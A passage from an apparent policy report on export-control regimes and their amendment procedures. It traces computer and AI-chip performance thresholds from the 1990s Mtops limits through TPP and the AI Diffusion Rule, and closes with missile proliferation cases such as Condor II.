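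An amendment affects exporters only once members write it into their own law. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members at the December 2025 plenary removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they now think have no military significance. They also revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The EU added the regimes' 2025 decisions to its own list on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the plenary ended. A European manufacturer of the temperature sensors presumably spent most of a year applying for licences that no Wassenaar member thought necessary. If a member submitted the proposal early in 2025, the whole process took about 20 months.

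Most of the 351 days passed before the European Commission, which updates the EU list, announced the update on 14 September 2026, 284 days after the plenary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object. According to the dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission amended the list six times between 2021 and 2025, and each update was published 63 to 91 days after adoption. A seventh measure, which removed Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general export licences, was adopted on 3 May 2022 and published in the Official Journal the next day. The EU can therefore move quickly when it treats a change as urgent, but it handles list updates as yearly maintenance.

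The missile regime changes its list even less. Its Annex of March 2024 marks changes in only one of 20 items. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), when the Commission announced the 2026 update, it cited 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the NSG and the Australia Group but none by the MTCR. Infrequent changes do little harm to the regime's main threshold, because it does not go out of date as AI limits do.

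### The chemical treaty's voting rule

The CWC has two amendment procedures. An ordinary amendment fails if any state votes against it, and otherwise every state that voted for it must ratify it. The negotiators realised that the schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals, would need a simpler procedure. Any member can propose a change to them. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and all the treaty's members have another 90 days to object. If nobody objects, the recommendation stands, and an approved change binds every member 180 days after the OPCW gives notice. An unopposed change can therefore take about a year.

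If a member objects, the decision passes to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. The Conference tries to reach consensus, but if it fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

Members first used this procedure to add chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union that were not on any schedule. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such chemicals to Schedule 1, and the Executive Council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which denies any part in the attack, objected and proposed its own list. The Conference approved the Western proposal and a revised Russian one in November 2019, both by consensus, and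 the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

That is also about 20 months, so the treaty was no faster than Wassenaar. But the change bound all 193 members at once, and no single government could have blocked it. In June 2018 the members had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. So Russian diplomats knew in 2019 that the other members could outvote them, which may be why they bargained. In a supplier regime, they could have blocked the change just by withholding their agreement.

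### Russia's veto since 2022

Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR, and it was chairing the MTCR when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) points out that because the regimes decide by consensus, Russia, like any other member, can veto changes to the lists and to membership. The other members therefore cannot expel it without its consent.

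Russia has reportedly vetoed new entries for emerging technologies, above all in Wassenaar, where EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes progress as "effectively stalled" since 2022. The European Commission was more cautious in the memorandum to its 2025 list update, first circulated without a number as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025). It wrote that the regimes did change their lists in 2024, but only in a few places, because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult.

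Both descriptions fit the record. Members still agreed on parachutes and temperature sensors in December 2025, but their statement includes nothing on chip-making or quantum computers, where many of them most wanted new controls. Outsiders cannot check exactly what Russia refused or why, because the discussions are confidential. The Commission's white paper relied on Senate testimony and think-tank papers for its account of the blocking.

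Russia has an obvious motive to block new Wassenaar entries. Western countries already refuse to sell it advanced electronics, so a new entry would add little to their restrictions. But India, Türkiye and South Africa are also members, and they have not joined the Western sanctions. A new entry would commit them to require a license to export the item, while a veto leaves them free to sell it to Russia without one.

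### National lists and the EU's 500 series

Governments that wanted the blocked controls adopted them at home first. Japan restricted chip-making equipment in 2023, and the Netherlands, Spain and other EU countries added items to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers, chip-making machines and other items to its own list, but let American companies ship them without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. This licence exception gave other governments a reason to copy the entries. The United States had bypassed the MTCR's members in a different way in 2020, by reinterpreting the rule on slow drones instead of amending it.

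National lists work poorly in the EU because its members trade with one another without customs checks. The Commission warned of "forum shopping". If the Netherlands lists a machine and a neighbour does not, a buyer could have the machine sent to the neighbour and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, and any member state may require licences for items on another's list, but none has to. The first compilation came out in October 2023 and the latest in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). More than half of the 27 members had extra controls of some kind by 2025, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

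In May 2024 EU foreign ministers and officials called for a new law that would let member states adopt Wassenaar controls even if Russia blocked them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). A year later the Commission relied instead on the existing regulation, which allows it to update the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as sufficient for updating the list, even though Wassenaar had not adopted them.

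This legal reasoning stretches the text. In January 2024 the Commission wrote that the EU lacked the legal means to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as surveillance technology. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. A company that lost business through the new entries might have grounds to challenge them in court. The political support is stronger than the legal reasoning, since every national government backed the step and neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped it.

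The new entries have numbers in the 500s. In the EU's scheme, the first digit after the letter shows where a control comes from. Entry 3A001 comes from Wassenaar, 3A101 from the missile regime and 3A225, which covers frequency changers, from the NSG. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added 3A501, which covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more and certain chips designed to work close to absolute zero, as needed in quantum computing. The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025.

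An older entry next to the new chip entry, 3A001.a.9, controls "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance threshold. Governments presumably did not read it as covering the general-purpose processors that train today's models, because they probably would not have needed the new entry if they had. Wassenaar's members had left the wording in place while the technology changed greatly.

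The EU extended the series in Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* lists the additions, which include more kinds of integrated circuit and equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on wafers, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times reports that the new chip controls cover some advanced computing circuits with digital processing units.

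The United Kingdom adopted its own 500-series entries in December 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced a further update, which covers the regimes' 2025 decisions and adds controls on chip-making equipment and advanced computing. The notice attributed the added controls to Britain's "wider international commitments". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026, to take effect on 1 December, according to the later version of the notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

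The EU was slow to get round Russia's veto. The new chip entry came 176 days after the member states' declaration, about half the time that ordinary Wassenaar decisions took to reach EU law a year later. But the Commission had argued for such controls in its white paper of January 2024, nearly 22 months before they took effect, and the United States had restricted AI chips in October 2022. The veto explains some of that delay. The rest came from European law, which tied the EU's list to the regimes so closely that the Commission had to reinterpret that law before it could act.

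### The case for a new regime

Some supporters of these controls want the willing suppliers to form a fifth regime. They argued for it soon after the invasion, when the United States and its allies had just agreed on export restrictions against Russia that went far beyond the regimes' lists. Many of those governments had long said their laws did not allow such controls, but they changed the laws within weeks. Supporters wanted to make the cooperation permanent before the urgency faded.

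They see two gaps in the present system. The first is that a member can veto the listing of an item even when it clearly falls within a regime's purpose. The second is that Wassenaar officially targets no state, so its members cannot use it to slow China's progress in key technologies or to keep surveillance equipment from governments that abuse it. A new regime could do both, and its members could agree on controls for named buyers and uses as well as for goods.

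Under the proposal, members would first write down the controls they already apply to Russia, then agree on a common rule for goods with a military end use in countries under an arms embargo. Each government would need the legal power to control items outside the old lists and would have to hire more specialists. In return, members would cut the licensing burden on trade with one another, and the United States would exempt member countries' exports from most of the rules it applies abroad. The old regimes would continue because national laws are still based on their common lists.

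Much of this has since happened without a founding document. The American licence exception rewards countries that adopt matching controls, and the EU and the United Kingdom have moved their lists closer together. But no new regime exists, and under the informal arrangement the United States alone decides the hardest question, which is whether a chip company in an allied country must follow American rules that its own government never agreed to. The Dutch trade minister's refusal in November 2026 to have policy "dictated" by the MATCH Act suggests that this arrangement will not satisfy the allies indefinitely.

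Supporters accept that China is a harder case than Russia, because allied companies sell far more there and the threat is less clear. They also accept that governments will struggle to separate security controls from trade protection. A British or Dutch official may well question whether a limit on a commercial chip protects the alliance when it also protects Nvidia's lead. That question is more awkward because the United States itself has approved large sales of AI chips to China.

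### What it costs to leave consensus

When countries write their own lists outside the regimes, the lists soon differ. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is above the American threshold of 4,800 for data-centre chips but below the EU's 6,000. A European company that designed an equally fast chip without American technology could probably export it without a licence under the new EU entry, while an American competitor would need one for China. Companies would have to classify the same chip separately for each market, and buyers would have a reason to order from the more lenient one.

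The bigger loss is in how many other countries adopt the controls. Non-members that copy the common lists do so partly because a broad group writes them, not just the West. They have less reason to copy entries drawn up by the United States, Britain and the European Union, particularly if they think the entries protect Western industry. China asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization over the American chip rules in December 2022, and has since adopted its own export controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and drones.

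But a list that nobody can amend also loses authority. If Wassenaar's members had waited for Russia, the common list would still have no performance threshold for AI chips, and countries that copy the list would lack one too. Consensus gives every member a stake in the result, but it works only while every member shares the purpose. The NSG could rely on it during the Cold War because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted other countries to get the bomb. Governments have no such agreement about who should have the best AI chips.

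### An amendment rule for AI

The table shows how these procedures would affect a limit on training compute, assuming, as before, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. The intervals start at different points because governments rarely publish when they began drafting. The American figure leaves out all the work done before the rule became public.

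| Change | Interval measured | Days | Compute that matches the ability 10²⁶ FLOP bought at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents added to the CWC schedules | Proposal to entry into force | About 600 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Wassenaar's 2025 decisions in EU law | Plenary to entry into force | 351 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| EU chip entry 3A501 | Member states' declaration to entry into force | 176 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
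| UK update of 2026 | Public notice to planned entry into force | 39 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |
| US rule on remote access | Public filing to entry into force | 3 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |

Morrison Foerster reports that the American measure was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. At the other extreme, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that took as long to take effect as the Novichok amendment would be about six times too high by then.

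The two main AI measures are limits on training compute and on chip speed. Over time, the compute limit becomes too loose, as the table shows, while the chip limit becomes too broad, because ordinary chips get faster until gaming cards and laptops cross it. Under a consensus rule, the existing number stays in force when members disagree. A member that wants weaker control over models therefore only has to refuse to update the compute limit. A member that wants stricter control over chips can likewise refuse to update the chip limit, at least until its own companies complain.

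Expiry dates would force members to review each number, but under consensus they would also give a blocking member more power than it has now, since it could end a control by refusing to renew it. A number that moves by formula is a safer default. Members could, for instance, control any chip with at least a third of the TPP of the fastest chip on general sale. The limit would be about 5,300 with the H100 as the benchmark, and it would rise to about 7,000 with AMD's faster MI325X, without a meeting. A formula keeps the list manageable for customs officers, but an A100 does not become less useful for training when AMD launches a new product, so somebody still has to judge whether it is safe to release the chips that fall below the new limit.

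Members could adapt the CWC's procedure by settling the criterion by consensus and leaving the number to technical experts. The criterion could be, for example, that the list covers chips that make frontier training practical. The experts' proposals would stand unless a third of the members objected. If the experts' work, the objection period and the change in national law each took 30 days, the new number would apply after 90 days. On the same assumption about algorithms, a compute limit would then be about a third too high when it took effect, which is tolerable if members revise it every year.

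CWC members can be outvoted because the treaty binds them, but an outvoted member of a supplier regime could go on selling. The regime would need either a treaty or a penalty for opting out. For instance, members could treat sales to a member that rejects a new entry as sales to an outsider, so that it would lose easy access to the listed chips. This would matter to a country that buys its chips from other members, but much less to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

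## Computer performance thresholds from the 1990s to today's AI chips

Governments limited exports of fast computers long before they worried about AI. Between 1993 and 2021, the United States and its partners raised or replaced their speed thresholds about a dozen times, usually because ordinary computers had reached the existing limits.

### Mtops and the first supercomputer limits

By the end of the Cold War, COCOM and the US government rated computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating combined the operations that a machine's processors could perform per second in ideal conditions. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, wrote in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating meant more raw power but did not show how fast a machine would run a particular program.

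Supercomputers were easy to control at first. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that they were large, few in number and dependent on the manufacturer for support, so it was hard to get one in secret. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries.

Setting performance thresholds became harder as smaller machines improved. In May 1991 COCOM's members judged that the best computers available outside their countries reached 26 Mtops, and they lifted controls on goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere. The US Commerce Department set its supercomputer threshold at 195 Mtops in 1992. By 1993 some engineers' desktop workstations had reached that level, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean companies outside COCOM.

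In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the supercomputer threshold to 2,000 Mtops. It also raised the general licensing limit from 12.5 to 194 Mtops, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), although the old restrictions stayed in place for China and the former Eastern bloc. Japan protested and raised its own supercomputer threshold only to 1,500 Mtops, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

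### The four country tiers of 1995

In his October 1995 *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls*, President Clinton argued that regulating computers "increasingly available in markets abroad" burdened industry without improving security. His administration sorted countries into four tiers by how likely they were to use a computer for weapons or pass it on, and the new rule followed in January 1996.

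| Tier | Examples | Licensing rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | Latin America, Central and Eastern Europe, much of Asia | Licence above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan | Licence above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Sales essentially banned |

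The United States drew up these tiers alone, and they sorted buyers, whereas the tiers in the missile and Wassenaar lists sort goods. The number of licences for supercomputer exports fell by almost 90 per cent after the reform, according to a statement at a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing.

Problems soon appeared in Tier 3, where sellers had to judge whether customers were civilian. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement and installed them at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and China sent it back in 1997.

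Congress responded in a defence law that November. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a Tier 3 country, and four departments had ten days to object. If any objected, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required officials to check on the machines after delivery and the president to justify to Congress every increase in the limits.

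The checks soon fell behind. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, though some were for machines that no longer needed a licence. The tiers lasted longer than the performance thresholds attached to them. The Clinton administration merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 in January 2001, but American rules still used Tiers 1 and 3 in 2023.

### A limit between the market and the weapons laboratory

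*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense departments, offered the government a way to set its thresholds. The lower bound was the speed of computers so common that no government could keep them from a determined buyer, and the upper bound was the speed at which important military work became practical. A threshold makes sense only between the two, so it no longer serves a purpose once common computers are fast enough for the military work.

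The upper speed is hard to establish because many weapons need little computing. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 Mtops, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes far more computing power, but it also requires data from real tests, which few countries have.

A 1998 follow-up study found 172 military applications that people had run on machines of up to 28,000 Mtops, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. Some might also run, more slowly, on weaker machines. When Clinton raised the Tier 3 limit from 20,000 to 28,000 Mtops in August 2000, his report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not identify which countries could use them. Most of it covered what the computer industry expected to sell in the next six months.

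The table shows the results of this approach for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The same limits applied to military buyers from August 2000. Each duration is the time from one announcement to the next.

| Limit (Mtops) | Announced | Months until replaced | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | October 1995 | 45 | Machines of up to 6,500 had become widely available |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | 7 | Faster mass-market processors were due within six months |
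| 20,000 | February 2000 | 7 | Eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 were due in early 2001 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | 4 | The outgoing administration considered the limits obsolete |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 12 | Makers began selling servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated at 190,000 |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | 51 | BIS changed the measure |

In July 1999, the White House called machines of 6,500 Mtops or less "uncontrollable". Wagner, in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, counts the January 2001 change as the sixth loosening since 1993. The performance limit doubled about every 16 months, following the market so closely that it mainly restricted machines that manufacturers were not yet selling in large numbers.

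The Commerce Department based this on the principle that a control works only above the level of foreign availability. The GAO explained that American law treated a product as available abroad if buyers could get enough of it elsewhere at comparable quality. This principle accounts for Goodman's lower speed, but an official who considers only foreign availability will keep raising a limit even after it has passed the speed needed for the work it was supposed to prevent.

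### Clusters of ordinary machines

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (December 2000) concluded that the whole approach had failed. It found that engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. For example, a buyer in a Tier 3 country could have imported three servers of 24,000 Mtops each without a licence, with a combined rating on paper of 72,000 Mtops.

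The auditors showed pictures of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Experts at Los Alamos agreed that people could build clusters almost anywhere but said that running them was harder, because operators without the manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

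The measure was also flawed because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between processor and memory. Government and industry experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The auditors described three alternative measures, none of which dealt with clusters, and recommended a panel of experts. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying the question but produced no evidence of it. Other critics wanted to abandon hardware limits. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred controls on software, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called for ending all computer export controls.

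BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access adds up the chips across linked data centres. This total is easier to check for AI than it was for computer clusters in 2000, because a large AI cluster needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, while a useful cluster then might have needed only a few dozen office computers.

### Adjusted peak performance

Wassenaar's members changed their measure of computer performance in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the change on 24 April 2006. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (BIS, 2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform in large quantities for video and sound. This overstated a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. Officials also wanted to distinguish ordinary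 servers from machines with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were particularly useful for weapons research.

Adjusted peak performance (APP) therefore counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is how many trillion of these operations each processor can perform per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, based roughly on how the two kinds performed in tests. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

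For example, suppose a bank buys a database server with 32 processors. Each processor has 60 cores (independent computing units), each performing 32 operations per clock cycle at two billion cycles per second. Each processor therefore performs 3.84 trillion operations per second, and the server performs about 123 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives an APP of 36.9 WT.

The new limit of 0.75 WT replaced the old one of 190,000 Mtops. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters of standard parts already ranked among the world's fastest computers, and it wanted to concentrate on specialised machines. The APP rules do not add up the performance of processors that communicate over an ordinary network, so a thousand servers linked this way have no combined rating. The change made the measure more accurate for single machines but did not solve the problem of clusters.

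Members raised the limit several times after that, including in December 2011 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012) and December 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*). In December 2021 they raised it from 29 to 70 WT because 32-processor servers for banks, hospitals and fraud detection were about to exceed the old limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The imaginary bank's server would have needed a licence before the change but not after it. Members expected the new limit to last "a few years".

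The United States did not apply the higher limit until 14 March 2023, because the 1997 law still required a report to Congress 60 days in advance. By then BIS had restricted AI chips under a different measure.

### Why APP misses AI chips

Nvidia's A100 shows why BIS needed another measure. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough to train most AI models, but only about 9.7 trillion on 64-bit numbers. Its APP is therefore 9.7 × 0.3, or 2.9 WT, less than a tenth of the bank server's. Even with the weight for vector processors, it would be only 8.7 WT.

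TPP multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length, which gives the A100 a score of 621 for 64-bit arithmetic and 4,992 for 16-bit. The US rules use the higher figure, while APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, the chip's weakest kind.

The table gives the performance limits in different versions of Wassenaar's list. The last column shows how many A100s a computer would need to exceed each limit, assuming the chips share memory, so that their performance is added together under the rules.

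| Version of the list | Limit (WT) | A100s needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | 1 |
| December 2014 | 8 | 3 |
| Before December 2021 | 29 | 10 |
| December 2021 | 70 | 25 |

A single A100 would have exceeded the 2005 limit, but Nvidia did not release the chip until 2020. By then, Wassenaar members had raised the limit to accommodate ordinary servers, doubling it about every two and a half years. A lower limit could still have missed AI chips, because the Wassenaar rules count a processor's speed as zero if it cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. An A100 without its 64-bit circuits would have an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) of zero and a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 4,992.

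BIS had good reasons in 2006 to leave low-precision calculations out of its performance measure, since weapons simulations needed high precision and low precision was mostly for video. Machine learning then made low-precision calculations more valuable than high-precision ones. Officials who choose a measure are predicting which calculations will matter, and BIS's prediction held for perhaps a decade.

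### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

In January 2003 the United States lifted controls on most exports of general-purpose processors, except those for military users in countries such as China and for states it accused of supporting terrorism. The October 2022 rules brought back limits on individual chips. They listed a chip if its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS now calls it, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. From 21 October, BIS also listed computers containing such chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

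A less restrictive entry covered chips that performed at least 8 trillion operations per second or had links of at least 150 gigabytes per second, according to Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place* (2022). These controls mattered mainly for sanctioned countries and for supercomputers in China.

The main entry covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a designer had to avoid only one. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the links of the faster H100, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, and sold that version as the H800. Chinese customers thus continued to receive chips that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes as slightly lower-performance. Each chip calculated as fast as the original, but the slower links made very large clusters less efficient.

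BIS closed this gap on 17 November 2023, about 13 months after the first limit took effect. It dropped the link condition and listed every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. The A800 and H800 immediately needed licences.

If BIS had limited only TPP, Nvidia could have redesigned its chips again by splitting the H100 into four, each with a TPP of 3,956, and customers could have linked them together. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors. An H100 has a density of 15,824 / 814, or 19.4, and so does each quarter of it. The rule lists data-centre chips with a density of at least 5.92 if their TPP is at least 1,600, so it covers the quarters too. A designer would have to split the H100 into ten to get below 1,600, and customers would then need ten times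 as many chips and the links between them.

A second tier covers less powerful data-centre chips, including those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get below a density of 1.6. Lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so in practice the rule limits a single piece of silicon to a TPP below 2,400.

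Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted these limits closely. It has a TPP of 2,368 on a die the size of the H100's, for a density of 2.9. Its arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, but its memory can deliver about 4 trillion bytes per second, against the H100's 3.35 trillion. According to IFP, it is about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running models. BIS had based its limits on arithmetic speed and density while customers' work was coming to depend more on memory. The H20 remained outside the controls for 17 months, until the government's letter to Nvidia in April 2025.

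Gaming chips pose a different problem because they perform much the same arithmetic as data-centre chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told BIS that separating the two is "to some extent intractable" (CNAS (2024)).

The TPP limit of 4,800 has lasted more than four years, about as long as the most durable Mtops limit. Officials in the 1990s raised their limits when faster products became common. BIS wants to keep China behind, so it has little reason to raise 4,800 just because American companies sell faster chips. However, the limit is probably due for review under the foreign-availability test, because Huawei's Ascend 910B is roughly as fast as the A100. The outcome would depend on whether Chinese factories can make enough of them.

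Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes growing interest in a sliding scale, under which the limit for China would rise as the best American chips improve. The Mtops limits were in effect a sliding scale tied to mass-market products, whereas one tied to the best chips would preserve the American lead.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration combined most of these ideas in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule set country tiers, limits on total computing power and a control on model weights. The first tier had 18 close allies, which could import chips without a numerical limit. Most other countries were in the second tier, each with a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The third tier covered China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and licence applications for them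 faced a presumption of denial.

The quotas addressed the flaw that clusters had exposed in 2000. Under the 1995 system, a buyer in a Tier 3 country could import any number of computers as long as each was below the limit. The 2025 quotas applied to the total, so a buyer could not avoid them by splitting an order into smaller machines.

But a licence exception for small orders reopened part of the gap. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a company in a second-tier country could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and no national limit applied to these shipments. Thirty companies buying the maximum could import 51,000 H100s, more than the whole national quota. The proposal warns that smugglers can register shell companies online for a few thousand dollars and suggests reducing the allowance to 200 chips. Smugglers could still reach the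 quota with 250 companies, but it would be harder to set up that many without attracting notice.

The country tiers also caused diplomatic trouble. In 2002 Poland and Switzerland were in the top tier for computers, so Americans could sell them machines of any speed without a licence. In 2025 both were in the middle tier and had quotas. Israel and India were outside the top tier both times. Explaining to a NATO ally why it has a quota when its neighbour does not is harder than telling it that its companies are buying too many chips.

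The rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted models less capable than the best one whose weights anyone could download, since a foreign buyer could use that model instead. This exemption adapted the older foreign-availability test. It would have removed controls without a vote or a new threshold, but officials would have needed a reliable way to compare models' abilities, and a single developer could have ended the control on many other models by publishing a strong one.

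The Diffusion Rule was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally did so only on 19 November 2026, in the remote-access rule, where it stated that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". The rule had stayed in the regulations for 673 days. Unlike most of the earlier limits, which ended because computers got faster, this one ended because of a change of government, before any exporter had used up a quota.

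## What the regimes prevented and what got through

We don't know whether the Diffusion Rule would have slowed anyone down, but the older lists have a longer record. Historians and former officials have studied missile and nuclear programmes that relied on imports, and analysts have estimated how many restricted AI chips reached China despite the controls. Most of this evidence suggests that controls caused delays and raised costs. A few programmes ended permanently, usually when financial and diplomatic factors also favoured ending them.

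### The cancelled Condor II

Argentina began the Condor II after losing the Falklands War in 1982. It wanted a missile that could carry 500 kg about 1,000 km, well inside Category I. Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, and Egypt acted as go-between. A US official told the Wisconsin Project that the plan was to develop the missile in Argentina and then pass the know-how for making it to both partners (*Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*). NTI, drawing partly on a case study by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, counts some 20 West European firms and more than 150 of their engineers in the project. The firms supplied motors, guidance and mobile launchers.

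The MTCR did not cut off these suppliers when it began in April 1987. Bowen reports that numerous West European firms were found the following winter to be supplying the Condor II project, although several of their governments had joined the regime. Companies from Switzerland and Sweden, which were not yet members, had also helped. The members singled out the project at their first policy meeting, in September 1988.

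By then the project had other troubles. In 1988 US prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. He later admitted illegally exporting 198 kg of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt left the project in 1989, and Iraq, short of money after its war with Iran, stopped paying the same year. Mistry estimates that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone, when its prices were rising 40 per cent a month. In Washington that September, American officials told President Carlos Menem that he would lose US credits if he continued. He gave in, and by 1993 Argentina had dismantled the missile, which had never made a test flight. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that the defence minister, Oscar Camilion, made clear that his country expected access to sensitive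 technology in return.

A working paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which advised Congress, says the partners abandoned the Condor II missile at least partly because export controls had made it more expensive. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, writing in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, gives the controls less credit and points to changes in Argentine politics, about $2 billion a year in American aid for Egypt, and Iraq's decision to build missiles by itself. Even if the controls deserve much of the credit for ending the Condor II, two of its three backers kept seeking missiles by other routes. It took a war and years of UN inspections to end Iraq's programme, and Egypt later turned to North Korea for help.

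### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

These three countries found suppliers that the regime did not cover or could not restrain. North Korea's Nodong, a missile with a range of about 1,000 km, became the basis for Iran's Shehab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri, according to Graham and Mistry's *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (2006). Russian entities helped Iran develop the Shehab-3 faster, according to an assessment quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *International Missile Defense Cooperation and the MTCR*. Russia was already an MTCR member at the time.

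Isby's *Barriers to Proliferation And Pathways to Transfer* cites a 1991 estimate, prepared for the CIA, that a developing country could build a short-range ballistic missile in about ten years alone or six with outside help. If that is right, even a perfect embargo would have delayed such a missile by only four years. Longer-range missiles took more time. In 1998, Isby described a "Scud barrier". The rocketry of the 1950s had spread, but it had not given its buyers an intercontinental missile. North Korea got past the barrier in 2017, when it tested a missile that could reach the United States.

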